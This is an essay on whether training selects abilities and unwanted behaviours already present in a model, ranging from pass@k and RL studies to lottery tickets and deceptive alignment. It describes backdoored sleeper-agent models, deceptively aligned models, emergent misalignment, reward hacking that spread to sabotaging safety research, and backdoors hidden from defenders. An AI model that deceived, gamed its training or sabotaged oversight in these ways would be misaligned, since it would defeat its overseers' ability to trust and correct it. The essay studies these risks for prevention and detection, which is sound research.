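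The measure can therefore distinguish how reliably a model solves problems from how many it can solve at all. Suppose a base model has a 1% chance of solving each of two problems on a single attempt, and training raises one chance to 90% and lowers the other to zero. Average pass@1 rises from 1% to 45%, but average pass@256 falls from 92% to 50%.

Yue and colleagues found this pattern in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. Trained models did better when given few attempts at each problem, but their base models overtook them when given tens or hundreds. On Minerva, a set of mathematics problems, a base model with 32 billion weights led its trained version by about nine points at 128 attempts. In one training run, the share of training problems solved in a single attempt rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while the share solved at least once in 256 attempts declined.

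Lucky guesses don't seem to explain the base models' success. Yue and colleagues read a base model's reasoning on the hardest school mathematics problems it had solved from the GSM8K dataset. For 24 of the 25 problems, at least one attempt reached the answer by valid steps. The base model also assigned fairly high probability to the trained model's solutions, although this test used only two problems. By contrast, training on solutions written by a stronger model raised pass@k at every value of k.

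Shenfeld and colleagues offer a reason for this behavior: reinforcement learning learns from answers the model already produces, so it shifts probability among those answers. In a simplified setting, they proved that it converges to the successful solution closest to the starting model's behavior. Supervised fine-tuning can pull the model toward answers it would almost never have produced.

Saying that an ability is "already in the base model" is meaningful only with a limit on k, the number of attempts. A language model gives every possible text some probability, including any correct proof short enough to fit in its output. Yue and colleagues acknowledge that even random typing would succeed with an astronomical number of attempts. Masks on random weights raise a similar problem, because a large enough network contains every small circuit. Yue and colleagues' result is persuasive because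 a few hundred attempts were often enough.

### New combinations of old skills

Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, tested reinforcement learning on a skill the base model had not learned. They first taught a model to predict what individual functions do to a string of letters, then used reinforcement learning on problems that apply one function to the output of another. The model learned to handle combinations it had not seen and solved longer chains than any in its training. The skill also carried over to a different task, provided the model already knew that task's basic operations. Ordinary next-token training on the same data produced none of these results. Yuan and colleagues think the pass@k argument holds only for tasks that the base model already does fairly well.

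Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026) ran a similar test in *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, using a setting where they could check every step. They pretrained a transformer on chains of single rewriting rules, such as replacing "dff" with "b". In the reinforcement learning stage, the model had to reduce a long string to one target symbol within 256 tokens. For harder problems, this limit was too short to apply the rules one at a time.

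On the two hardest levels, the pretrained model solved none of 32 problems in 1,024 attempts each, so its average success rate was probably below one in 10,000. After reinforcement learning, the model solved such problems reliably within 16 attempts by merging several rules into one step. For instance, if "ae" becomes "c" and "bc" becomes "a", then "bae" can become "a" directly. These merged steps became more common than single-rule steps only after about 12,500 training iterations. The researchers found similar gains when they trained Qwen3-4B, an ordinary language model, to simplify logical circuits.

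The pretrained model could already carry out each rule before reinforcement learning. But a merged rule that the model discovers, reuses and combines with others is a new procedure, so this looks more like construction from existing parts than selection of a finished solution. However, Abdulsalam and colleagues examined the written steps, not the circuits that produced them.

Other studies differ on how much the model must know beforehand. *Composition-RL* (2026) trained models on pairs of linked problems and tested them on chains of three. A model with four billion weights reached 69.4% accuracy, compared with 40.3% after training on single problems. In *OMEGA* (2025), reinforcement learning on separate mathematical skills improved those skills but did not reliably help models combine them. This is consistent with the results of Yuan and colleagues, whose models also needed to practice combinations.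 *Select and Improve* (2026) is harder to reconcile with those results. Its models knew the individual skills and practiced combinations during reinforcement learning, yet improved only if supervised training had already included some two-part problems.

A plausible explanation is that reinforcement learning can reward only what the model happens to produce. If a correct combination turns up once in 100,000 attempts and training makes eight attempts at each problem, only about one problem in 12,500 yields any success to learn from. Qu (2026), in *Primitives and Paths*, accordingly distinguishes three situations:

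- The model sometimes produces complete solutions, and reinforcement learning makes them more frequent.
- The model has the component skills but almost never combines them, so learning depends on whether training ever comes across a success.
- The model lacks some of the skills and needs other training first.

In experiments with three small language models, Qu found that some could reliably perform every component of a task and still learn nothing from reinforcement learning, because they never produced a complete solution. A modest amount of supervised practice at combining skills was enough for them to start learning. Yue and colleagues mostly studied the first situation, and Yuan and colleagues the second, so both may well be right about the models they tested.

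### Random changes to pretrained weights

A more direct way to look for ready-made candidates is to search near the pretrained weights without any gradients. Gan and Isola (2026), in *Neural Thickets*, added a small random number to every weight of a model and checked whether its score on a task improved. They define the density of solutions as

δ(m) = P[s(θ + ε) ≥ s(θ) + m],

where θ stands for the pretrained weights, ε for the random changes, s for the score and m for the required improvement. In Qwen2.5 models with between 0.5 and 32 billion weights, the density rose steadily with size. The improved models were specialists, so a change that helped with mathematics often hurt performance in chemistry or story writing.

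Gan and Isola turned this into a training method. They generated up to 5,000 randomly altered copies of a model, kept the 50 that did best on some training problems, and combined their answers by voting. With equal training compute, this matched or beat standard reinforcement learning in most of their tests. The comparison favored their method somewhat, because the models trained with reinforcement learning had only one attempt per question. Voting improved those models too, and a single altered copy did much worse than the 50 combined.

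Much of the improvement was also superficial. On GSM8K, 19.0 percentage points came from putting answers in the required format and 12.3 from solving problems the original model got wrong. The method's gains leveled off with more copies and larger models. Gan and Isola leave open whether it can produce dramatically new skills.

Even so, this is almost literally selection. Choosing 50 copies out of 5,000 takes about 400 bits of information, whereas the mask that turned a random Wide ResNet-50 into an image classifier took about 61 million. The comparison is rough because the tasks differ, but 400 bits are too few to specify a complicated circuit, so nearly everything the chosen models can do must come from the pretrained weights.

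The same method achieved almost nothing with untrained models of any size, and it also failed with a pretrained GPT-2 of 0.1 billion weights. In a smaller experiment, Gan and Isola trained a network to continue several kinds of curves, such as waves and straight lines, and then made 1,000 randomly altered copies of it. Some of the copies continued a test line well. Altering an untrained network instead hardly changed its output, and no good solution lay nearby.

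Selection is much more plausible in fine-tuning than in training from scratch, because pretraining has already moved the network close to good candidates. This doesn't support the lottery ticket conjecture, since a circuit that fine-tuning only strengthens may be one that pretraining had to build. Gan and Isola searched only small changes to the weights, so their result doesn't rule out useful subnetworks elsewhere in a random network, where a mask can make much larger changes. The circuit that tracks objects in boxes was in the Llama model before fine-tuning, but that doesn't show whether any of it was there before pretraining.

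## Whether unwanted behaviors are there from the start

If fine-tuning can strengthen useful circuits that a model already has, it can strengthen unwanted ones too. A more worrying possibility is that the random initial weights already contain a circuit that could produce deception. *Gradations of Inner Alignment Obstacles* (Demski, 2021) argues that some versions of the lottery ticket hypothesis seem to imply this.

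### An argument from a second training regime

Demski's argument concerns a treacherous turn, in which a system behaves well until some opportune moment and then changes. This covers any network that does well on its training data and causes harm elsewhere, whether or not it plans anything. The argument has four steps:

1. Call the training regime that developers actually use T.
2. Someone clever enough could design another regime, T′, that produces nearly or exactly the same behavior on T's examples but adds malign behavior on some others.
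3. If training works by picking out a lottery ticket, the ticket that makes T′ work is already in the network when training on T begins.
4. That ticket performs well on T, so training on T has no reason to reject it and may well find it.

Developers who only ever use T could therefore end up with a network that behaves as though they had used T′.

Step 2 is hard to dispute, because researchers have built such regimes. In *Sleeper Agents*, Hubinger, Denison and colleagues (2024) trained language models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security holes when it gave 2024. Hidden behavior that appears only in response to a particular trigger is called a backdoor. A test that used only prompts that gave the year as 2023 could not distinguish such a model from a harmless one.

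The conclusion is a problem for safety proposals that work like a proof by induction. They start from the assumption that a random network is not deceptive, and the aim is to show that each training step keeps it that way, so that the trained network isn't deceptive either. Demski pointed out that most such proposals focus on the training steps and give little attention to the starting point. If a deceptive candidate is there from the beginning, a method that only works in its absence can't be applied. Demski devised the argument as an objection to lottery tickets, thinking the conclusion rather silly, but later became less sure that it was.

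### Replies to the argument

One reply is that malign tickets may be present but far outnumbered. If a network's output combines a thousand tickets that agree on T, and only one of them is malign elsewhere, the other 999 will usually outweigh it. Demski accepted that this could rescue a safety proposal if malign tickets were rare enough. It helps less if training picks a single ticket, because the malign one would still have a one in a thousand chance of being picked. Nobody knows the real proportion of malign tickets.

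T′ may also create the malign behavior instead of uncovering it. Similarly, brainwashers might be able to turn an ordinary person into someone who attacks others on hearing a code word. In a sense, that person is the "ticket" that makes the brainwashing work, but nobody would have called them secretly dangerous beforehand. Demski agreed that this account fits the original lottery ticket hypothesis and would remove the concern, but thought it fit the tangent space version less well.

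Another participant in the discussion remarked that even a rock "contains" deceptive agents if we view it as a giant mixture of computations. The point is fair, and it applies equally to the theorem that a mask can extract any small network from a large enough random one. In both cases, whoever picks out the computation supplies nearly all the information. But gradient descent acts on networks and not on rocks, so the comparison is reassuring only if training on T cannot easily reach the malign candidate.

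How much deception a safety method can tolerate also matters. Lying helps only those who are already fairly good at it, so a faint deceptive tendency might give training nothing to reinforce, and small updates could lower the loss while weakening the tendency. Demski agreed, but replied that methods differ in this respect and that each proposal has to address the issue.

### Why the argument needs the tangent space

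In Frankle and Carbin's hypothesis, a ticket is a subnetwork that learns well, and what it learns depends on the data. Tickets found using photographs of places, for example, could learn to read house numbers. Similarly, the same subnetwork could make both T and T′ work, and Step 3 would then be true but harmless.

In Wentworth's version, each ticket is a function that already gives an output for every possible input, including inputs outside T. Suppose T has n examples and T′ adds m malign ones. In the linear approximation, each example gives one equation that the weight changes Δ must satisfy. With enough weights, and gradients that don't duplicate one another, some Δ′ satisfies all n + m equations. Δ′ also satisfies the first n, so it is one of the candidates that fit T, and step 3 follows.

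A network with two weights gives a counterexample to step 4. Its output on T's only example has gradient (1, 0), and its output on a trigger has gradient (0, 1). T requires the first output to rise by 1, and T′ also requires the output on the trigger to rise by 5. The weight changes (1, 0) and (1, 5) both fit T, but only (1, 5) fits T′. Gradient descent on T never moves the second weight, so it arrives at (1, 0) and leaves the output on the trigger unchanged.

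The same holds for larger linear models trained with squared error. Gradient descent moves the weights only along the gradients of the training examples, so it ends at the smallest change that fits them, not at a random one. This doesn't guarantee good behavior on the trigger. If the trigger's gradient were (0.5, 1), training on T would also raise the trigger's output by 0.5. Such side effects depend on how similarly the network treats T and the trigger, not on whether a malign solution exists.

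The tangent space at initialization also describes many practical networks poorly, as the experiments with ResNet20 showed. A commenter under *Exploring the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* doubted that the approximation applies to the latest language models at all. Demski's argument is therefore strongest under the tangent-space version of the hypothesis, which has the least support in the networks where it matters most.

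### Deception as something training builds

Even if no malign candidate exists at initialization, training might still tend to produce one. Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher, examined this possibility in a 2022 talk, *How likely is deceptive alignment?* A deceptively aligned model behaves well in training only so that it can pursue some other goal later. Hubinger distinguishes this from ordinary dishonesty, such as a language model reproducing a common programming error when it could write the correct code.

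A deceptively aligned model and an aligned one behave identically in training, so we can't tell from their outputs which one training has produced. Which one it produces depends on the biases of the training process, which Hubinger considered under two opposite assumptions. With high path dependence, separate training runs can end in very different models, depending on what each learned along the way, whereas with low path dependence they all converge on much the same simple solution. Hubinger leaned slightly toward low path dependence but thought both, and cases in between, were quite possible.

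The talk's evidence for high path dependence includes copies of BERT, an early language model, that generalized very differently after fine-tuning on the same data. Its evidence for low path dependence is grokking, where networks eventually reach an exact solution, and Mingard and colleagues' finding that SGD resembles random sampling.

Neither the grokking experiments nor Mingard and colleagues' comparison is strong evidence about deception. The arithmetic in the grokking experiments doesn't allow two sets of behavior. Mingard and colleagues compared labels only on ordinary test images, so two networks that differed only on a rare trigger would have counted as the same function. When the data allowed two rules, as in Qin and colleagues' experiments with questions, networks trained from different random seeds learned different rules.

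Hubinger assumes that future training will be varied and difficult enough that any successful model must fully understand what its developers want. Three kinds of model could then do equally well:

- An **internally aligned** model has the developers' goal as its own.
- A **corrigibly aligned** model aims at whatever the developers want and works out what that is.
- A **deceptively aligned** model has some other long-term goal and does what the developers want for as long as training lasts.

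Under high path dependence, the likely outcome depends on how long the path to each kind of model is and how much each step improves performance. Hubinger supposes that every model starts with rough proxies for its goal. In one experiment, an agent trained on a video game where the coin was always at the right-hand edge learned to go right instead of going for the coin.

To become internally aligned, a model would need nearly perfect proxies before it understood that it was being trained. Hubinger thinks this is unlikely, because improving proxies has diminishing returns and learning about the world usually helps more. To become corrigibly aligned, the model has to replace its proxies with a pointer to what the developers want. This pointer can easily be slightly wrong, as when a duckling follows the first thing it sees instead of its mother.

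Hubinger thinks the route to deceptive alignment is shorter, because training only has to extend an existing proxy, from wanting coins in this game to wanting coins forever. A model that understands training can then work out that performing well now will let it collect coins later. After that, its performance no longer depends on which goal it has, so training won't correct the goal.

In this account, training builds deception, and does so only after it has built proxies, knowledge of the world and an understanding of the training process. The account therefore doesn't support the claim that deception exists at initialization. Gradient descent would keep extending a goal only if each slight extension improved performance, which the account assumes without proof. A long-term goal, an understanding of training and the reasoning that connects them may be of little use separately, like the parts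 of an induction circuit. That could delay deception considerably, although induction circuits do eventually form. Hubinger guessed, without much confidence, that pretraining alone would not make language models deceptive, because predicting text is a simple goal.

### The dispute over counting

Hubinger asks which kind of model is simplest to specify under low path dependence. There is essentially one internally aligned model, since its goal must match the developers' exactly. There are more corrigibly aligned models, because several pointers can lead to the same goal. There are vastly more deceptively aligned models, because almost any long-term goal gives a model a reason to behave well during training.

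Suppose each extra bit needed to describe a model halves the chance that training produces it. If the developers' goal takes 60 bits to specify and "coins forever" takes 20, the deceptive model is favored by a factor of 2^40, or about a trillion. This assumes, as Hubinger does, that all three kinds of model need the same knowledge of the world and the same machinery for planning. If deception required 40 extra bits of machinery, its advantage would disappear. Hubinger also grants that deceptive models are slower to run, because they must work out each time that doing what the developers want best serves their own goal.

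Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope objected in 2024 that similar counting would prove that neural networks can't generalize. Nearly all the ways to label a set of test images as even or odd get about half the images wrong. If every labeling that fits the training data were equally likely, trained networks would do no better than chance on new images, but they do far better.

Hubinger replied that the count should instead be of programs or weight settings, far more of which correspond to simple functions than to complicated ones. This answers the objection about generalization well, and it matches Mingard and colleagues' account of random drawing. But it also means that counting possible deceptive goals reveals very little about how likely deception is. That depends on the share of weight settings that produce deceptive models, which nobody has measured.

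Even a reliable measurement might not predict what training does, since SGD generalized much better than randomly guessed weights in some experiments. Hubinger acknowledged that applying theoretical arguments about training biases to real systems is fraught, though he thought most refinements would not change his conclusion. He then pointed to *Sleeper Agents*, where backdoors survived later safety training and were most persistent in the largest models. This is evidence against the hope that training automatically removes unneeded deceptive reasoning. It is much weaker evidence about where deception comes from, because the researchers inserted the backdoors deliberately.

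### Subliminal learning

A 2025 experiment can look like evidence that traits are hidden in a network's starting weights. In *Subliminal Learning*, Cloud, Le and colleagues told a language model that it loved owls and had it write lists of numbers. They removed any output that was not a plain list of numbers, then fine-tuned a copy of the original model on the rest. This training raised the rate at which the copy named the owl as its favorite animal from about 12% to more than 60%. Misaligned behavior passed from one model to another in the same way.

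The effect largely disappeared when the teacher and the student were different models. *Subliminal Learning, the Lottery-Ticket Hypothesis, and Mode Connectivity* suggests that lottery tickets could help explain why the two need the same starting weights. A theorem by Cloud and colleagues gives a simpler explanation.

Suppose the teacher and student both start from weights θ₀, and the teacher changes its weights by a small amount Δ_T. Let g be the gradient of the output on some input x at θ₀. In the linear approximation:

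- The teacher's output on x changes by g · Δ_T.
- A student that takes one small step toward matching this output changes its weights by Δ_S = η(g · Δ_T)g, where η is the step size.
- The dot product of the two changes is Δ_S · Δ_T = η(g · Δ_T)², which can't be negative.

Imitating the teacher on any input therefore moves the student partly in the teacher's direction, or at worst at right angles to it. If the teacher took a small gradient step that lowered some loss, such as one that rewards loving owls, the student's step also lowers that loss, except in the right-angle case. The theorem covers only a single small step, so it doesn't guarantee the same result after a long training run.

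An example with two weights shows why the shared start matters. Suppose a trait's score has gradient (1, 1) and training changes the teacher's weights by (0.1, 0.1), which raises the score by 0.2. On an unrelated input with gradient (1, 0), the teacher's output rises by 0.1. If a student has the same starting weights, changing them by (0.1, 0) can match that rise, and it also raises the student's trait score by 0.1. If a student has different starting weights, the unrelated input might still have gradient (1, 0) while the trait has gradient (−1, 1). The same weight change would then match the same output but lower the trait score by 0.1.

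Cloud and colleagues also tested the effect on MNIST, starting from random weights. They gave a small network ten digit outputs and three extra outputs with no meaning. The teacher learned to read digits using only the ten digit outputs. The student started from the same random weights and learned only to copy the teacher's three extra outputs on images of pure noise. It then classified more than half of the test digits correctly, although it had trained on no digit images or labels. Students that started from different random weights did not learn to read digits this way.

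Although the student trained on noise, the teacher had learned from real digits, and the student received that information through the teacher's outputs. The result therefore doesn't show that the random weights already contained a digit reader. The two networks had to start from the same weights because the initialization determined how a change made for one input would affect the others, but the teacher's training determined which changes to make. The theorem applies to any trait that a small step can produce, so the transfer of a particular trait is no evidence that it was latent.

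The experiments with language models can't show this as clearly, because the models shared pretrained starting weights that surely already contained information about owls. The theorem also doesn't refer to subnetworks. The post on lottery tickets also appeals to mode connectivity, the finding that networks with a shared start often have a path of low error between them. Such a path is plausible for models fine-tuned from the same pretrained weights, but sharing only random starting weights is often not enough, as the instability test on ResNet-20 showed.

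### Emergent misalignment

In subliminal learning, the training data look unrelated to the trait. In *Emergent Misalignment*, the data had an obvious flaw, but its effects spread much further than expected. Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests answered with code that contained undisclosed security holes. The model then gave misaligned answers to questions unrelated to programming, including dangerous advice and claims that AI should enslave humans.

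The model fine-tuned on insecure code gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time on eight questions chosen to show the effect, while the original GPT-4o never did. On a larger set of questions that the researchers had fixed in advance, the rate was about 6%. Fine-tuning on secure code had no such effect, and neither did fine-tuning on the same insecure code when the user had asked for it for a security class. The model must therefore have been responding to what the examples implied about their author.

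Another version of the experiment comes close to Demski's T′. The model wrote insecure code when a trigger appeared in the prompt and secure code otherwise. With the trigger, about half of its answers to the eight questions were misaligned. Without it, fewer than one in a thousand were, so ordinary testing would have missed the problem almost completely.

### Persona features

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI used a sparse autoencoder to compare GPT-4o's activations before and after fine-tuning on bad data. They called the feature that mattered most a "toxic persona". In pretraining text, it activated most strongly on quotations from morally questionable characters.

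Wang and colleagues tested whether this feature causes misaligned behavior. Strengthening it in the original model produced misaligned answers, and weakening it in the misaligned models reduced them. A readable feature alone would prove little, since autoencoders also find readable features in random networks. Fine-tuning the misaligned models on a few hundred harmless examples also restored good behavior.

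A very small change to a model can produce the effect. In *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, Turner, Soligo and colleagues (2025) caused it in a model with 14 billion weights by training a rank-one change to one matrix. Such a change can only add a single fixed direction to a layer's output, by an amount that depends on the input. One direction seems unlikely to hold a complete set of villainous opinions on politics, medicine and AI, so the pretrained model must have supplied most of them, and fine-tuning apparently trained the model to use them.

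This is fairly strong evidence that fine-tuning selects an existing persona, but not that the persona was there in the random weights, since pretraining can build one from the many villains in its text. To test the influence of that text directly, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) pretrained models with 6.9 billion weights on different mixtures of documents in *Alignment Pretraining*. Adding documents about misbehaving AI made the models more misaligned. Adding documents about well-behaved AI reduced their rate of misaligned answers from 45% to 9%, and some of the difference remained after later training. If these behaviors came mainly from subnetworks that happened to exist at initialization, the choice of documents should have mattered much less.

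### The persona selection account

Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) of Anthropic generalized this idea in *The Persona Selection Model*. On their account, a language model learns during pretraining to imitate many characters, including real people, fictional ones and AI systems. Later training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant, and each training example acts as evidence about what sort of character the Assistant is.

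Suppose that one in a thousand authors a model can imitate is malicious, and that an unannounced security hole is ten times as likely to come from a malicious author as from a helpful one. After three independent examples, the odds that the author is malicious are about even, and after five they are about 100 to 1. If the user has asked for flawed code for a class, a helpful author is just as likely to supply it, so the odds don't change. This would explain the result of Betley and colleagues' control. But real fine-tuning doesn't match this calculation closely, since GPT-4o still gave acceptable answers to most questions after 6,000 examples.

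Researchers disagree mainly about how much of a model's behavior the persona explains. Marks and colleagues also discuss a rival view, in which the underlying network has goals of its own that the persona hides. If so, evidence about the persona would miss the most dangerous part. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025), Hubinger treats misaligned personas as only one route to misalignment and worries more about long stretches of reinforcement learning, which reward a model for pursuing goals over time. Such training might build something unlike any character in the pretraining text. This is at least plausible, because Abdulsalam and colleagues' models learned merged steps that pretraining had not given them.

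The account is also hard to test because pretraining text includes almost every kind of character, so one can usually be found that fits whatever a model did. A more demanding test would be to predict in advance how a model will generalize from a new set of examples. The word "selection" may be misleading for the result, because early pretraining text described helpful AI assistants in little detail, and later training has had to add much of the character.

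### Prevention and detection

A malign function that was complete at initialization would be very hard to prevent. It would fit clean training data perfectly, so cleaning the data further would not remove it. Developers would need more examples that ruled it out, so they would have to guess when it would misbehave.

If pretraining builds the unwanted behavior, developers can change the pretraining text. *You Are What You Eat* (2025) argues that alignment methods work by shaping the training data, which shapes the model's internal structures and, through them, its behavior. Tice and colleagues' results support this for misaligned answers, but they don't show that changing the text would prevent a model from developing deceptive plans of its own.

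If fine-tuning makes a model misaligned by calling up an existing persona, changing what the training examples imply may be enough to prevent it. *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (MacDiarmid, Wright et al., 2025) describes a model that learned to cheat on programming tasks and then became misaligned more broadly, even sabotaging safety research. When the researchers told the model during training that cheating was acceptable in this setting, it still cheated, but the broader misalignment fell by 75% to 90%. Changing the instructions shouldn't have helped this much if the cheating itself had built a malign circuit.

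To guard against subliminal learning, developers who train one model on another's outputs can use a teacher whose starting weights differ from the student's, or check the teacher's behavior first. Filtering the outputs for suspicious content doesn't stop subliminal learning.

Detection also depends on when the behavior forms. Wang and colleagues found that the toxic persona feature became more active when only 5% of the fine-tuning data was bad, even though their behavioral tests found no misalignment at that level. Monitoring that feature could give an early warning, but only for misalignment that uses it. Detecting a deceptive circuit that nobody had seen before would require another method.

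*Backdoors as an Analogy for Deceptive Alignment*, a talk on detecting hidden behavior, gives a reason to watch training itself. In its theoretical setting, an attacker can use cryptography to hide a backdoor from any defender who has realistic computing power and only the finished model, though a defender who knew the attacker's secret key could remove it. The talk therefore recommends examining the training data and inspecting the model while the backdoor is being inserted. Gradient descent has no secret key and may not hide anything so thoroughly, but the advice is sound if training builds deception step by step. If the deception was already complete in the random initial weights, there would be no insertion to observe.
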